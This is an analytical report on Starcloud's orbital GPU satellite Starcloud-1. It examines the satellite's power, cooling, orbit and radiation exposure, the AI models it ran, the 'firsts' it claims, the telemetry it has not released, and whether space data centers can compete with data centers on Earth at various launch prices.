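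Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the satellite carries five Nvidia GPUs, including the H100 that gets the press coverage. Press reports in March 2026 said that another of the five, an A6000 workstation GPU, failed during the launch. Rockets shake their cargo hard, but a better mount or more vibration testing can often prevent such a fault. Five GPUs are too small a sample to give a useful failure rate, since the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Starcloud still has to count launch losses in its overall failure rate, because nobody can replace a dead card in orbit. Johnston said that chips failing even 10% more often than on Earth would wipe out the savings on energy.

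Starcloud-1 may generate much less power than the roughly 1 kW usually cited. In December 2025 GeekWire reported that Starcloud-2 would have about 100 times the generating capacity of Starcloud-1, and Payload's *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1B Valuation* repeated the ratio in March 2026. Around the same time, Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the next satellite would supply around 8 kW. If both figures are right, Starcloud-1's solar panels generate only about 80 W, and the 1 kW figure is what its computer draws from a battery in short bursts. That would also explain the apparent cut in Starcloud-2's power, because the company would not have planned a 100 kW satellite in the first place.

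Starcloud has not confirmed this reading. If it is correct, Starcloud-1's mass per kilowatt generated would be 750 kg/kW instead of 60, and a computer drawing 1 kW could run for at most 8% of the time, or 700 hours a year, even if nothing else on board used electricity. The H100 alone draws a maximum of 350 to 400 W or 700 W, depending on the version, according to *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026). Starcloud has not said which version it flew.

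The cooling system also ruled out continuous operation. Starcloud submerged the motherboard, power electronics and GPUs in a phase-change material, which absorbs heat as it melts. The temperature stays fairly steady until all the material has melted. Then the computer has to stop while the heat escapes through the satellite's outer surface and the material becomes solid again. "We can't run that continuously," Johnston told Sequoia Capital, adding that the purpose was only to prove how the hardware works.

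The company has not named the material or given its mass. Paraffin wax, a common choice, absorbs about 200 kilojoules per kilogram as it melts, so 10 kg of wax could absorb the heat of a 1 kW computer for about half an hour:

10 kg × 200 kJ/kg ÷ 1 kW = 2,000 seconds

Starcloud has not described the shielding either, but the phase-change material would have stopped some particles. Five centimeters of wax puts as much mass in a particle's path as 17 mm of aluminum, more than the 10 mm that Google's researchers assumed for their example satellites. The liquid-cooled chips on later satellites will not be surrounded by phase-change material, so good results from Starcloud-1 might not apply to them without extra shielding.

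### An orbit with regular eclipses

Tracking data from November 2026 show that Starcloud-1 orbits at about 500 km and that its orbit is not sun-synchronous. Some reports put it at about 325 km, and reports disagree on whether the orbit is sun-synchronous. Orbital Radar's *STARCLOUD-1* gives an altitude of 496 to 500 km on November 2, and SONIK's *STARCLOUD-1*, from a network of ground stations, gives 498 to 502 km on November 6. SatNOGS's *STARCLOUD-1*, an entry in a database run by volunteers who listen to satellites, gives the orbit's tilt as 45.4° on November 26. A sun-synchronous orbit at the same altitude needs a tilt of about 97.4°.

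Starcloud-1's orbit has this tilt because of the launch it used. The satellite shared SpaceX's Bandwagon-4 flight with 17 other payloads, and the main one was a South Korean military radar satellite. Bandwagon flights go to mid-inclination orbits, while SpaceX's Transporter flights go to sun-synchronous ones, as Via Satellite's *Weekend SpaceX Bandwagon Mission Launches 18 Payloads to Mid-Inclination Orbit* (2025) explains.

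Starcloud-1's orbit is tilted 45.4° to the equator, so Earth's bulge turns the orbital plane about 5.4° west each day. Tracking data for November 6 and 26 show the same drift. A sun-synchronous plane turns about 1° east each day, matching the Sun's apparent motion. Starcloud-1's plane instead makes a full turn relative to the Sun in about 57 days, and the satellite enters Earth's shadow on almost every orbit, for up to 36 of the orbit's 95 minutes. At best, it avoids eclipses for two or three days around a solstice.

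So the flight did not test near-continuous sunlight. By November 26, 2026, the satellite had completed 5,923 orbits, nearly all with an eclipse, so its solar panels and wiring had heated and cooled thousands of times. A satellite in Starcloud's planned orbit at 600 km would go through about 6,900 shorter eclipses in five years. A year of output readings from Starcloud-1's panels would therefore be useful evidence, but Starcloud has not published any.

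Starcloud-1's orbit also exposes its chips to less radiation than the orbit planned for later satellites. It stays within 45.4° of the equator, so it avoids the regions near the poles that are poorly protected from radiation. It does cross the inner radiation belt over the South Atlantic, but at 500 km, where there are fewer trapped protons than at the planned altitudes.

### Is it still working?

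Starcloud-1 has not re-entered. SONIK put its altitude at deployment at 511 to 515 km, so it lost only about 13 km in its first year. At 325 km, the thicker air would probably have brought it down within months.

Orbital Radar estimates that the satellite will re-enter in one to three years, but it may stay up longer. If the air's density doubles with every 40 km of descent, the satellite's rate of fall in its first year implies nearly four more years in orbit. A more active Sun would shorten that by expanding the atmosphere. Starcloud plans for its later satellites to work for five years, and Starcloud-1 may re-enter before or soon after it reaches that age.

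Starcloud-1's radio still works. Over 30 days in October and November 2026, SONIK's stations picked up the satellite on 64% of 74 attempts, and they received the latest data on November 7. The signals seem to come from Starcloud-1. In February, the volunteer satcolintel5 (2026, *Suggested Edit for Satellite*) matched ten observations over 36 hours to the object that the US military's catalog lists as Starcloud-1. But SatNOGS has no decoder for the signal, so volunteers can receive it but can't read its data.

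A working transmitter shows that the satellite has some power and basic control, but not that the GPUs still run. The clearest public statements about the H100 date from March 2026, when Johnston described it as working and The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres* reported that it was operating in orbit. The H100's claimed operation therefore covers about four months of the satellite's year in space.

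### The AI models it ran

Starcloud has announced its results by month and has not given a date for its first contact with the satellite. Soon after launch, volunteers heard signals on 400.5 MHz, a frequency that Starcloud-1 shared with another satellite from the same flight. In *SpaceX F9*, a discussion on the Libre Space Foundation's forum, they thought the narrower of two signals was probably Starcloud's.

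By December 2025, Starcloud had run inference in orbit with a model from Gemma, a family of models that Google had already trained and that anyone can download. Someone asked the model for a witty first statement as "the very first AI running in space", and it generated a greeting that called Earthlings "a fascinating collection of blue and green".

The same month, Starcloud announced that it had trained a language model in orbit. It trained the model on the complete works of Shakespeare using nanoGPT, a compact program by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. GeekWire quotes one of the model's answers: "They can it like you from me speak." Incoherent answers like this are normal for a very small model trained on little text.

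Starcloud says that in December its satellite also became the first to run a version of Gemini, Google's main commercial family of models. Starcloud has not said which version it ran, how large the model was or how many requests it answered.

Work for customers came next. In December, Johnston told GeekWire that the H100 would start analyzing images in 2026 from Capella Space, which has its own radar satellites. Press reports in March said this work had begun, and Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud-1 was already running jobs for military customers. He said a radar satellite may collect 5 gigabytes a second but can send only about 1 gigabit a second to the ground, which is 40 times slower, so operators throw away or never use 90% of the data. A computer in orbit could find a ship in the images and send down only its position. Starcloud has not published any results from the radar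 work or explained how the images reach Starcloud-1.

All these jobs are tiny compared with commercial AI. The Shakespeare model in Karpathy's nanoGPT instructions has about 10 million adjustable numbers and trains in about three minutes on a single A100, the H100's predecessor. Starcloud has not given the size of its own model, but the quality of the answer suggests a similar size. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that training a leading model would take a data center at least as large as the biggest on Earth, which he put at perhaps 300 MW. That is 300,000 times the 1 kW of power usually reported for Starcloud-1.

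Inference is closer to the planned business, because one H100 can run a useful model by itself. But a commercial GPU serves many users at once for most of the day, which keeps the chip hot and the memory full. A short run that ends before the phase-change material has melted puts much less strain on the power supply and cooling.

### Which "firsts" hold up

No earlier flight of an H100 is known, so that claim stands. Nvidia went further and called the H100 the first "state-of-the-art, data center-class GPU" in space. HPE, a US computer maker, had already sent Nvidia T4s to the International Space Station in February 2021 as part of its Spaceborne Computer-2. The T4 is also a data-center GPU, though a small one that draws at most 70 W, so Nvidia's claim holds only if the T4 does not count as "state-of-the-art".

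Starcloud says the H100 is 100 times more powerful than anything flown before, which is too high if the space station's computers count. By Nvidia's published peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 is about 12 to 15 times as fast as the T4 used on the station. A ratio near 100 is plausible for the small Jetson computers that some earlier satellites carried.

Starcloud was not the first to train an AI model in space. Lupu and colleagues from the California Institute of Technology and The Aerospace Corporation list several earlier cases. The European Space Agency's OPS-SAT, launched in 2019, retrained a model with live data from its own flight. A satellite that the Italian company D-Orbit launched in 2022 trained a model to detect clouds. Both satellites used low-power processors.

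Lupu and colleagues trained a model on a GPU in orbit on August 8, 2025, three months before Starcloud-1's launch. They used a Jetson on a satellite about the size of a shoebox. The model learned to pick out the Moon in 40 thermal images that people had labeled on the ground, and the training took about 13 minutes. In January 2026, the satellite used the trained model to turn towards the Moon.

Starcloud makes the narrower claim that Starcloud-1 was the first spacecraft to train a large language model. This seems correct if nanoGPT counts as a large language model. Lupu and colleagues agree on the order of events but call Starcloud's model a small language model.

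The claim that Gemma was the first language model to run in space is doubtful. *SpaceMoE* (2026) reports that Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was in orbit by November 2025. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026) reports that another language model, compressed to fit limited hardware, ran on IMAGIN-e, a computing payload on the space station. Establishing which model ran first would require exact dates for all three.

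### The telemetry Starcloud has not released

Starcloud says it has collected an enormous amount of telemetry, the readings a satellite sends back about its own condition. It does not appear to have released this data in any paper, talk or regulatory filing. Lupu and colleagues published much more about a far smaller computer, as the next table shows.

| Measurement | Starcloud-1 | Lupu and colleagues' satellite |
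|---|---|---|
| Time switched on | Not published | About 45 hours in a year |
| Electrical power drawn | Not published | Not published, but GPU load recorded every second |
| GPU temperature | Not published | Rose 1–4°C during training |
| Damaged files | Not published | None at 6 or 12 months |
| Restarts or faults | None due to the H100 by March 2026 | No sign of faults from ionizing radiation |
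| Wrong results from the GPU | Not published | Not tested |

The number of hours the H100 ran matters most, because a clean record is hard to interpret without it. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the H100 had never needed a restart because of a fault in the chip itself. At the rate implied by Google's beam test, about 0.03 crashes a year, an H100 would have had only a 1% chance of crashing even if it had run nonstop for four months, so the absence of a crash is unsurprising.

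Memory errors would be more informative. Scaled up for the H100's larger memory, Google's results imply about 8.5 uncorrectable errors a year, each of which would normally require at least a restart of the program. An H100 that ran continuously for four months would have had about a 6% chance of having none. If it ran 8% of the time, the chance would have been about 80%. A record with no such errors could therefore mean that the H100 is considerably tougher than Google's chip or that Starcloud rarely switched it on.

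Silent errors don't cause restarts, so counting restarts would miss them. Starcloud could look for them by running the same job with the same settings on the ground and in orbit, then comparing the outputs. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) describes a similar check with IMAGIN-e. The team ran a model that detects clouds and floods, and the model's scores in orbit exactly matched those from two computers on the ground.

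In the first IMAGIN-e runs in orbit, running the model heated the computer nearly to its temperature limit, and the computer shut down automatically. This had not happened in the laboratory, probably because the heat conditions and power-protection settings were different. The team had to use fewer processor cores to make the model run reliably. Johnston says Starcloud has tested its next cooling system in a vacuum chamber, but a chamber test can miss problems of this kind.

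Starcloud has commercial reasons for keeping its data private, since Johnston regards the company's knowledge of heat and ionizing radiation as its main asset. But hours of use, temperatures and error counts would reveal little about how to build a satellite. Lupu and colleagues' flight shows that a small team can publish such data within a year or so.

### Which design assumptions the flight tested

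The table compares the assumptions behind Starcloud's later satellites with the public evidence from Starcloud-1. "In part" means the flight exposed the hardware to only some of the relevant conditions, or Starcloud has released only some of the results.

| Area | Assumption | Tested? | Evidence from Starcloud-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A dawn-dusk orbit gives sunlight almost all the time | No | Its orbit has an eclipse on nearly every lap |
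| Power | GPUs can run on solar power with at most a small battery as a buffer | No | Probably ran in short bursts from a battery |
| Power | A complete satellite can weigh 15 kg/kW | No | 60 kg/kW, or about 750 kg/kW if the panels generate 80 W |
| Power | Thin silicon cells age slowly without glass | No known test | No description of the cells or their output |
| Cooling | Pumped liquid and a large radiator can cool the GPUs | No | Used phase-change material instead |
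| Cooling | GPUs can run at full power without a break | No | Could not run continuously |
| Ionizing radiation | A commercial data-center GPU can work in low Earth orbit | Yes, for some months | Ran and trained AI models on an H100 |
| Ionizing radiation | Errors are rare enough for paying customers | In part | No H100 restarts reported by March 2026; no error counts or hours |
| Ionizing radiation | Chips can withstand conditions at 600–850 km near the poles | No | Flies at about 500 km, between 45.4° north and south |
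| Ionizing radiation | Drives and power electronics are reliable enough | In part | Johnston said both might need more attention |
| Lifetime | GPUs survive launch | In part | The H100 survived; an A6000 failed |
| Lifetime | Panels withstand repeated eclipses | In part | More than 5,900 orbits, but no output readings |
| Lifetime | The satellite and its GPUs work for five years | In part | Radio working after one year; present state of the GPUs unknown |

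## Starcloud's cost comparison and the price of launch

In their 2024 white paper, Feilden and colleagues calculated that running a 40 MW cluster for ten years would cost $167 million on land and $8.2 million in orbit, apart from costs they considered equal. Most of that gap depends on a launch price of $5 million for 100 tonnes, or $50 per kilogram, far below any price available today. Starcloud now expects to match the cost of data centers on Earth once launches cost about $500 per kilogram. At that price, the launch alone would cost about $0.17 for each kilowatt-hour Starcloud-3 supplied over five years, nearly four times the US wholesale price of electricity.

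### How the white paper reaches $8.2 million

A 40 MW cluster running continuously for ten years uses 3.5 billion kWh of electricity, which makes up most of the cost on land.

| Item | On land | In orbit | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $140 million | $2 million | 3.5 billion kWh at $0.04; price of the solar array |
| Launch | – | $5 million | One launch for computers, array and radiators |
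| Cooling | $7 million | – | 5% of the electricity |
| Backup power | $20 million | – | Price of commercial equipment |
| Shielding | – | $1.2 million | 40 tonnes at $30 per kilogram |
| Total | $167 million | $8.2 million | |

Neither total includes the chips, the other computer hardware or the enclosure, which is a building on land and the satellite's body in orbit. Feilden and colleagues assume these cost about the same in both places. They list 1.7 million tonnes of cooling water for the cluster on land but don't give its cost.

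They estimate the price of energy in orbit by dividing the cost of the launch and the solar cells by the electricity used:

($5 million + $1.2 million) ÷ 3.5 billion kWh ≈ $0.0018 per kWh

They round this to $0.002, which is 22 times cheaper than the average US wholesale price of $0.045.

### Errors inside the comparison

Some of the inputs are inconsistent. A $5 million launch that carries 100 tonnes costs $50 per kilogram, but Feilden and colleagues give the price as about $30 and use that figure for the shielding. If one launch carries the whole cluster, it also carries the shield, so the $1.2 million for shielding counts that launch cost twice. The comparison lists the solar array at $2 million, but the white paper's cell price of $0.03 per watt gives $1.2 million. None of these errors changes the total by more than about $1 million.

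The number of launches is a bigger problem. The comparison includes one launch for everything, but elsewhere in the white paper Feilden and colleagues write that the arrays and radiators would need about as many launches as the computers. Each 40 MW cluster would therefore need two launches. At $5 million per launch, the second would raise the price of energy to only $0.0032 per kWh, one-fourteenth of the wholesale price, but at a realistic launch price it could eliminate the saving.

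Even two launches look too few on the white paper's own figures. The first launch would carry 40 tonnes of shielding, leaving 60 tonnes for about 300 racks of servers, or 200 kg per rack. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 servers weighs about 1.4 tonnes on Earth. Feilden and colleagues expect to make the racks lighter, but they would have to remove about 85% of the mass. Nvidia's goal for Kyber Galaxy, its computer for low Earth orbit, is to remove two-thirds.

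In the second launch, solar cells producing 1,000 watts per kilogram would weigh 40 tonnes. Even if the array needed no frame or cables, that would leave 60 tonnes for about 63,000 square meters of radiator, or less than 1 kg per square meter. Turyshev considers 2 to 10 kg per square meter representative.

In an independent analysis, *Feasibility Analysis of Starcloud's $8.2 Million Space Data Centre*, angadh estimated a total of up to 22 launches, including four for the solar arrays and four for the radiators. The estimate for the arrays is based on the International Space Station's, so better technology could reduce it. If all 22 launches were full, the cluster would weigh 55 kg/kW, close to the top of Turyshev's range for a complete satellite.

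The comparison also treats backup power unequally. Feilden and colleagues include $20 million in the ground cluster's cost for equipment that keeps it running when the grid fails. Starcloud's GPUs would have no backup power and would stop during every eclipse, which adds up to 4.3% of the year at 600 km. A ground cluster could also omit the backup equipment if its customers accepted that much downtime.

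An operator pays for a launch at the start but for electricity over ten years. At 8% interest, the $167 million bill on land is equivalent to paying about $119 million at the start.

Leaving out the chips makes the saving look much larger than it would be for a customer. If a GB200 rack costs about $3 million, a common estimate, 300 racks cost $900 million. Adding that to both sides gives $1,067 million on land and $908 million in orbit, which makes the orbital cluster 15% cheaper instead of 20 times cheaper. The chips would also need replacing during the ten years, which in orbit means paying for another launch as well as new chips. The comparison does not include that launch.

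### The comparison at today's launch prices

Published launch prices are far above $50 per kilogram. *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market* (Zou and Burch, 2026) cites SpaceX's IPO filing, which gives about $2,700 per kilogram for the first version of Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, and $1,400 for the larger Falcon Heavy. SpaceX also suggests that Starship could cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which implies $185 or less.

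The next table applies these prices to three possible masses for the 40 MW cluster: 100 tonnes (one launch), 200 tonnes (two launches) and 600 tonnes (Starcloud-3's target of 15 kg/kW).

| Launch price per kilogram | 100 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 600 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (white paper) | $5 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $185 (SpaceX's goal for Starship) | $19 million | $37 million | $111 million |
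| $500 (Starcloud's current threshold) | $50 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| $1,400 (Falcon Heavy) | $140 million | $280 million | $840 million |
| $2,700 (Falcon 9) | $270 million | $540 million | $1,620 million |
| Price at which orbit costs as much as land | $1,650 | $825 | $275 |

At Falcon Heavy's price, launching a single 100-tonne load would use up most of the claimed saving of $159 million, and launching two would far exceed it. The last row shows that even with all the white paper's other figures, including its very low price for the solar array, a cluster as heavy as Starcloud-3 would need launches at $275 per kilogram to break even. If the satellites lasted five years instead of ten, Starcloud would have to launch everything twice, and the break-even price would fall to about $136 per kilogram.

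Many customers also pay more than these prices. Zou and Burch explain that the usual price per kilogram is the price of a launch divided by the most the rocket can carry. A customer who books a whole rocket and uses half its capacity pays twice as much per kilogram. Adapters, testing, insurance and the fuel to reach the final orbit can all cost extra.

Customers with small satellites can share a rocket, but they pay more per kilogram. SpaceX's 2026 price for a shared flight to sun-synchronous orbit is $350,000 for the first 50 kg and $7,000 for each further kilogram, according to New Space Economy. At that rate, a satellite as heavy as Starcloud-1 would cost $420,000 to launch.

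### What Starcloud has claimed since 2024

Starcloud's public estimates for its first commercial satellites have become less optimistic. By late 2025, the company was describing energy in orbit as ten times cheaper than on Earth, down from 22 times. In 2026, its chief executive, Johnston, gave three different prices.

Johnston expects Starcloud-3 to supply power at about $0.05 per kWh, but only if commercial Starship launches cost about $500 per kilogram, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation*. He told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud had agreed on $0.03 in a letter of intent with one customer, compared with $0.08 on Earth. He said energy would cost much less than half a cent in the "end state", including the launch.

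These prices could each be right for a different generation of satellite. Only the last, half a cent, fits the claim that energy will be ten times cheaper, since it is about a tenth of the wholesale price of $0.045. Starcloud-3's projected $0.05 is slightly above that wholesale price, though below the $0.08 that Johnston uses for Earth, which presumably includes delivery and other charges.

Johnston separately told McKinsey that the infrastructure to power and cool the chips would cost under $5 million per megawatt in orbit, compared with $12 million to $15 million for a data center on Earth. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he put the cost on Earth at $15 million to $20 million. A satellite needs no chillers, cooling towers, large batteries or converters from alternating to direct current. The white paper counted only some of these savings and treated the cost of the enclosure as equal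 in orbit and on Earth.

### Can Starcloud-3 supply power at $0.05 per kWh?

Starcloud-3's target mass of 3 tonnes for 200 kW is six times the mass per kilowatt in the white paper's cost comparison, which fitted 40 MW into 100 tonnes. Over five years of continuous running, the satellite would supply 8.76 million kWh. At $500 per kilogram, the launch alone would cost:

3,000 kg × $500 ÷ 8.76 million kWh ≈ $0.17 per kWh

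Launch costs alone would fall to $0.05 if Starcloud spent no more than $438,000 on each launch, or $146 per kilogram. They would also reach that figure if the satellite worked for 17 years, or if it worked for ten years and the launch price were $292 per kilogram. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the satellites might outlast their planned five or six years, because running them costs almost nothing once they are in orbit. But after 17 years, the chips would be many generations old.

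Alternatively, Starcloud may count only part of the satellite's cost as the cost of energy. Launching 29% of the satellite's mass, or 876 kg, would cost $0.05 per kWh. The servers, their shielding and the radiator don't generate electricity, so Starcloud could reasonably assign their launch costs to computing or cooling. The next table shows the launch price needed to reach each of Johnston's energy prices, depending on which parts Starcloud counts. It excludes the cost of building those parts.

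| Energy price per kWh | Whole satellite, 3 tonnes | Array only, 1.2 tonnes | Array only, 0.4 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $146/kg | $360/kg | $1,095/kg |
| $0.03 | $88/kg | $217/kg | $657/kg |
| $0.005 | $15/kg | $36/kg | $110/kg |

An array of 1.2 tonnes would match the best in Turyshev's survey of spacecraft arrays, and the 0.4-tonne array would match the unbuilt design by Gaalema and colleagues. Starcloud could therefore reach $0.05 at a launch price of $500 if it counted only the array and made it about 40% better than the best in the survey.

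However, that calculation leaves out the price of the array. At $5 per watt, the lowest future price Gaalema and colleagues give for a complete space array, the array would cost $1 million and add $0.11 per kWh. Starcloud would also have to pay to launch the rest of the satellite.

If the whole satellite's launch is counted as an energy cost, even SpaceX's goal for Starship would not bring that cost down to the projected $0.05 per kWh. At $185 per kilogram, launching Starcloud-3 would cost $0.063 per kWh. At $500 per kilogram, launching a satellite within Turyshev's range of 34 to 59 kg/kW would cost between $0.39 and $0.67 per kWh. The projection therefore depends as much on Starcloud's mass target and on which launch costs it counts as energy costs as it does on Starship.

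### Where the $500 threshold comes from

Johnston's case is stronger on infrastructure costs. If these were low enough, an orbital data center could compete even with expensive energy. One megawatt of Starcloud-3 satellites would weigh 15 tonnes and cost $7.5 million to launch at $500 per kilogram. Adding $5 million for the hardware gives $12.5 million, within the $12 million to $15 million he gives for a data center on Earth. The data center on Earth would also spend $2 million on electricity over five years at the wholesale price.

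With these inputs, Johnston's threshold is correct for the first five years. The satellites then burn up in the atmosphere, while the building, power connections and much of the cooling equipment on Earth can keep working. The next table extends the comparison to 15 years, assuming the ground infrastructure lasts that long and Starcloud replaces its satellites twice.

| Cost per megawatt, without chips | On Earth | In orbit at $500/kg |
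|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, first five years | $12–15 million | $5 million |
| Launch, first five years | – | $7.5 million |
| Electricity, first five years | $2 million | – |
| Total over five years | $14–17 million | $12.5 million |
| Total over 15 years | $18–21 million | $37.5 million |

Over 15 years, running GPUs in orbit costs about twice as much as running them on Earth. To match the cost on Earth, Starcloud would need a launch price of about $65 to $130 per kilogram. Johnston's higher figures for Earth, up to $20 million for infrastructure and $0.08 per kWh, raise the break-even price to between $230 and $345 per kilogram.

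Including interest favors orbit, because a data center on Earth requires more of its money at the start. At 8% interest, the full range of Johnston's figures gives thresholds from $145 to $475 per kilogram. New chips may also force ground data centers to replace their power and cooling equipment early. If that equipment lasted only ten years, the range would be about $250 to $650, so $500 would be low enough only with some of Johnston's higher cost estimates for Earth.

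The $5 million for hardware matters as much as the launch price. It equals $5 per watt, which would cover only the solar array at the lowest future price given by Gaalema and colleagues, with nothing left for the radiator, satellite body, thrusters or laser links. Starcloud has not published a breakdown. Johnston expects costs to fall as the company builds satellites in large numbers, which is plausible but untested for hardware of this kind.

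Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the threshold could rise to nearly $1,000 as land with building permits becomes more expensive. He argued that each new data center on Earth makes the next one more expensive because companies use the easiest sites first. To make up for the satellites' short lives, though, permits and land would have to add several million dollars per megawatt. He also said that solar panels in orbit produce eight times as much energy as panels on Earth, but this is true only for the least sunny parts of the US.

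Johnston warns that a 10% higher failure rate among the chips would cancel the savings on energy, and hardware prices support this. At $3 million per GB200 rack, the chips and servers for a 200 kW satellite would cost about $5 million. Losing a tenth of them early would waste $500,000, more than the $394,000 the satellite could save on wholesale electricity.

Failures elsewhere on the satellite matter just as much, because the chips are lost if the satellite stops working. Zou and Burch put the failure rate of individual Starlink satellites at around 10%, compared with about 40% for similar small satellites launched between 2000 and 2016. If Starcloud's satellites failed that often early in their lives, the lost chips alone would cost more than the electricity saved.

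### Can Starcloud book the launches it needs?

Starship reached orbit for the first time in September 2026 and released a group of new Starlink satellites, as Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026) reported. The next flight, on November 13, carried 26 more, according to EconoTimes' *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf* (2026).

On November 14, SpaceX caught the upper stage from that flight with the mechanical arms of its launch tower, 22.5 hours after liftoff. The arms had made three earlier catches, all of boosters, the rocket's lower stage, according to Boyle (2026) in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*. SpaceX lost the booster this time because its engines stopped too soon during the return, and its guidance system steered it into the Gulf of Mexico, Greenwood (2026) reported in *What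 Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*.

Low launch prices depend on flying both stages many times with little repair work between flights. According to Gene (2026) in *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship*, the caught stage could fly again within weeks, but SpaceX first has to inspect its heat shield and engines. Dominik (2026) notes in *A New Era for Space Launch?* that the reused Starship boosters had flown only twice each by late October, while a Falcon 9 booster can fly more than 30 times. The catch removes one of the main technical doubts about Starship, but it provides little evidence yet of what a launch will cost.

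Johnston told Sequoia Capital in March that he expected the first Starlink satellites to fly on Starship in late 2026 or early 2027, and other companies' satellites 12 to 18 months later. The Starlinks flew somewhat earlier than he expected. The same 12-to-18-month gap would now put the first flights for other companies between September 2027 and March 2028, which would fit Starcloud's plan to launch Starcloud-3 in 2028. He told McKinsey that the date could slip to 2029 or 2030.

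SpaceX may use much of Starship's early capacity itself. Dominik expects Starship to concentrate on Starlink and on Starmind, SpaceX's orbital computing service. She notes that the rocket's release mechanism accepts only wide, flat satellites similar to Starlinks, and that SpaceX has not said when a version for other payloads will be ready. Starcloud has therefore designed Starcloud-3 to fit the existing mechanism. Johnston says one Starship could carry 50 of the satellites, which would together weigh 150 tonnes and supply 10 MW.

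Starcloud would then depend on a competitor, SpaceX, for its largest expense. Johnston acknowledges that SpaceX will have lower costs because it owns the rocket. SpaceX also has little reason to charge Starcloud only what a launch costs, at least until another company has a reusable rocket of similar size. Each $100 that SpaceX adds to the price per kilogram would raise Starcloud-3's launch cost by $0.034 per kWh.

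SpaceX made 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025 but has stopped taking reservations for flights after 2028, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX has stopped taking Falcon 9 bookings past 2028* (2026). The last flights will likely be in the early 2030s, according to Dominik, but those places belong to customers who have already booked. Starcloud had planned to keep launching small satellites on Falcon 9 if Starship was late, but unless SpaceX changes its policy, it can do so only until the end of 2028.

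Other companies offer little relief for now:

- Blue Origin's New Glenn, which can lift 45 tonnes to low Earth orbit, exploded on its launchpad during a ground test in May 2026. Pad repairs will probably delay new bookings until 2027.
- United Launch Alliance's Vulcan has spent most of its time grounded because of booster faults.
- Rocket Lab's Neutron had not reached the launchpad by August 2026.
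- Cowboy Space, a rival of Starcloud, is developing its own rocket to launch 20,000 orbital data centers and aims for a first flight in late 2028, according to Wall (2026), in *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers*.

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that only a rocket with a reusable upper stage could come close to Starship on cost, and that developing one takes five to ten years.

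Apart from the two Starcloud-2 flights in 2027, Starcloud has booked very little launch capacity and has announced no launch contract for Starcloud-3. Part of the money it raised in August is for buying future launch capacity. In The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*, Johnston says it would be "challenging for us" if Starcloud could not book any SpaceX flights for 2029.

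Johnston wants to build 100 satellites a week, enough to fill two Starships. At that rate, Starcloud could sustain at most 26,000 satellites if each lasted five years, less than a third of the 88,000 in the FCC application. Maintaining all 88,000 would take 352 Starship launches a year, even if every rocket carried 50 satellites.

### Why other satellites' data can pay sooner

Starcloud doesn't have to match prices on Earth to earn money from its first satellites, because customers such as radar-satellite operators collect more data in orbit than they can send down.

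Johnston gives the example of searching 10 terabytes of ocean images for a ship. Sending them to the ground at 1 gigabit per second takes about 22 hours of transmission. A satellite in low Earth orbit stays in view of a ground station for only about ten minutes at a time, so a single station would need more than 130 passes. Sending the images to a Starcloud satellite over a laser link at 25 gigabits per second would take 53 minutes.

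The Next Web reported that Starcloud agreed in May 2026 to buy more than 50 laser terminals of this speed from SpaceX for over 25 satellites, many more satellites than it has booked launches for. The customers' satellites also need compatible lasers, or a connection to a network that has them, and many now in orbit have only radio.

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that contracts of this kind pay about 1,000 times as much per GPU-hour as contracts on Earth. For a rough comparison, suppose an 8 kW Starcloud-2 satellite carries five GPUs and weighs 480 kg, the same mass per kilowatt as Starcloud-1. Its launch would cost about $3.4 million at SpaceX's price for shared flights. At an assumed Earth rate of $2 per GPU-hour, the five GPUs would earn only $438,000 in five years of continuous use. At $2,000 per GPU-hour, they would earn enough to cover the launch in about two weeks of continuous use.

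A Starcloud-2 satellite could therefore sit idle most of the time and still be profitable if a few customers pay such prices. Starcloud has not published the value of any contract. Its customers could put more powerful processors on their own satellites, which would reduce the data they need to send to Starcloud or to the ground.

Johnston says this business can support the company until Starship is ready, however long that takes. It would also pay for flights that test the radiators and power systems Starcloud-3 needs. But it cannot provide enough demand to fill a 20 GW constellation. To do that, Starcloud would have to win customers who could use a data center on Earth instead. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud is "a terrible business" to anyone who doubts that launch costs will fall.

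## Independent estimates of the cost of computing in orbit

In Forethought's model, the most complete public one, computing in orbit would match the cost of a data center on Earth at a launch price of about $100 per kilogram. Starcloud expects about $500 per kilogram to be enough. Some other analysts expect costs to match in the 2030s, while others expect orbit to stay more expensive. They disagree mainly about how much satellites will weigh, what they will cost to build and how many of their chips will fail. Free electricity matters less because electricity is only about 7% of the cost of AI computing.

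### What free electricity can save

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, modeled the yearly cost of a typical US data center with 1 GW of computing equipment. It assumes an electricity price of $0.0834 per kWh and equipment that draws 71% of its full power on average. Cooling and other overheads add 14%. The yearly electricity bill is therefore:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

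The data center costs $8.5 billion a year, including the servers, network and building, so free electricity could save at most 7%. Over five years the saving is about $3 billion per gigawatt, or $590,000 for a 200 kW satellite. That is more than the $394,000 saved at wholesale prices, because data centers also pay for delivery.

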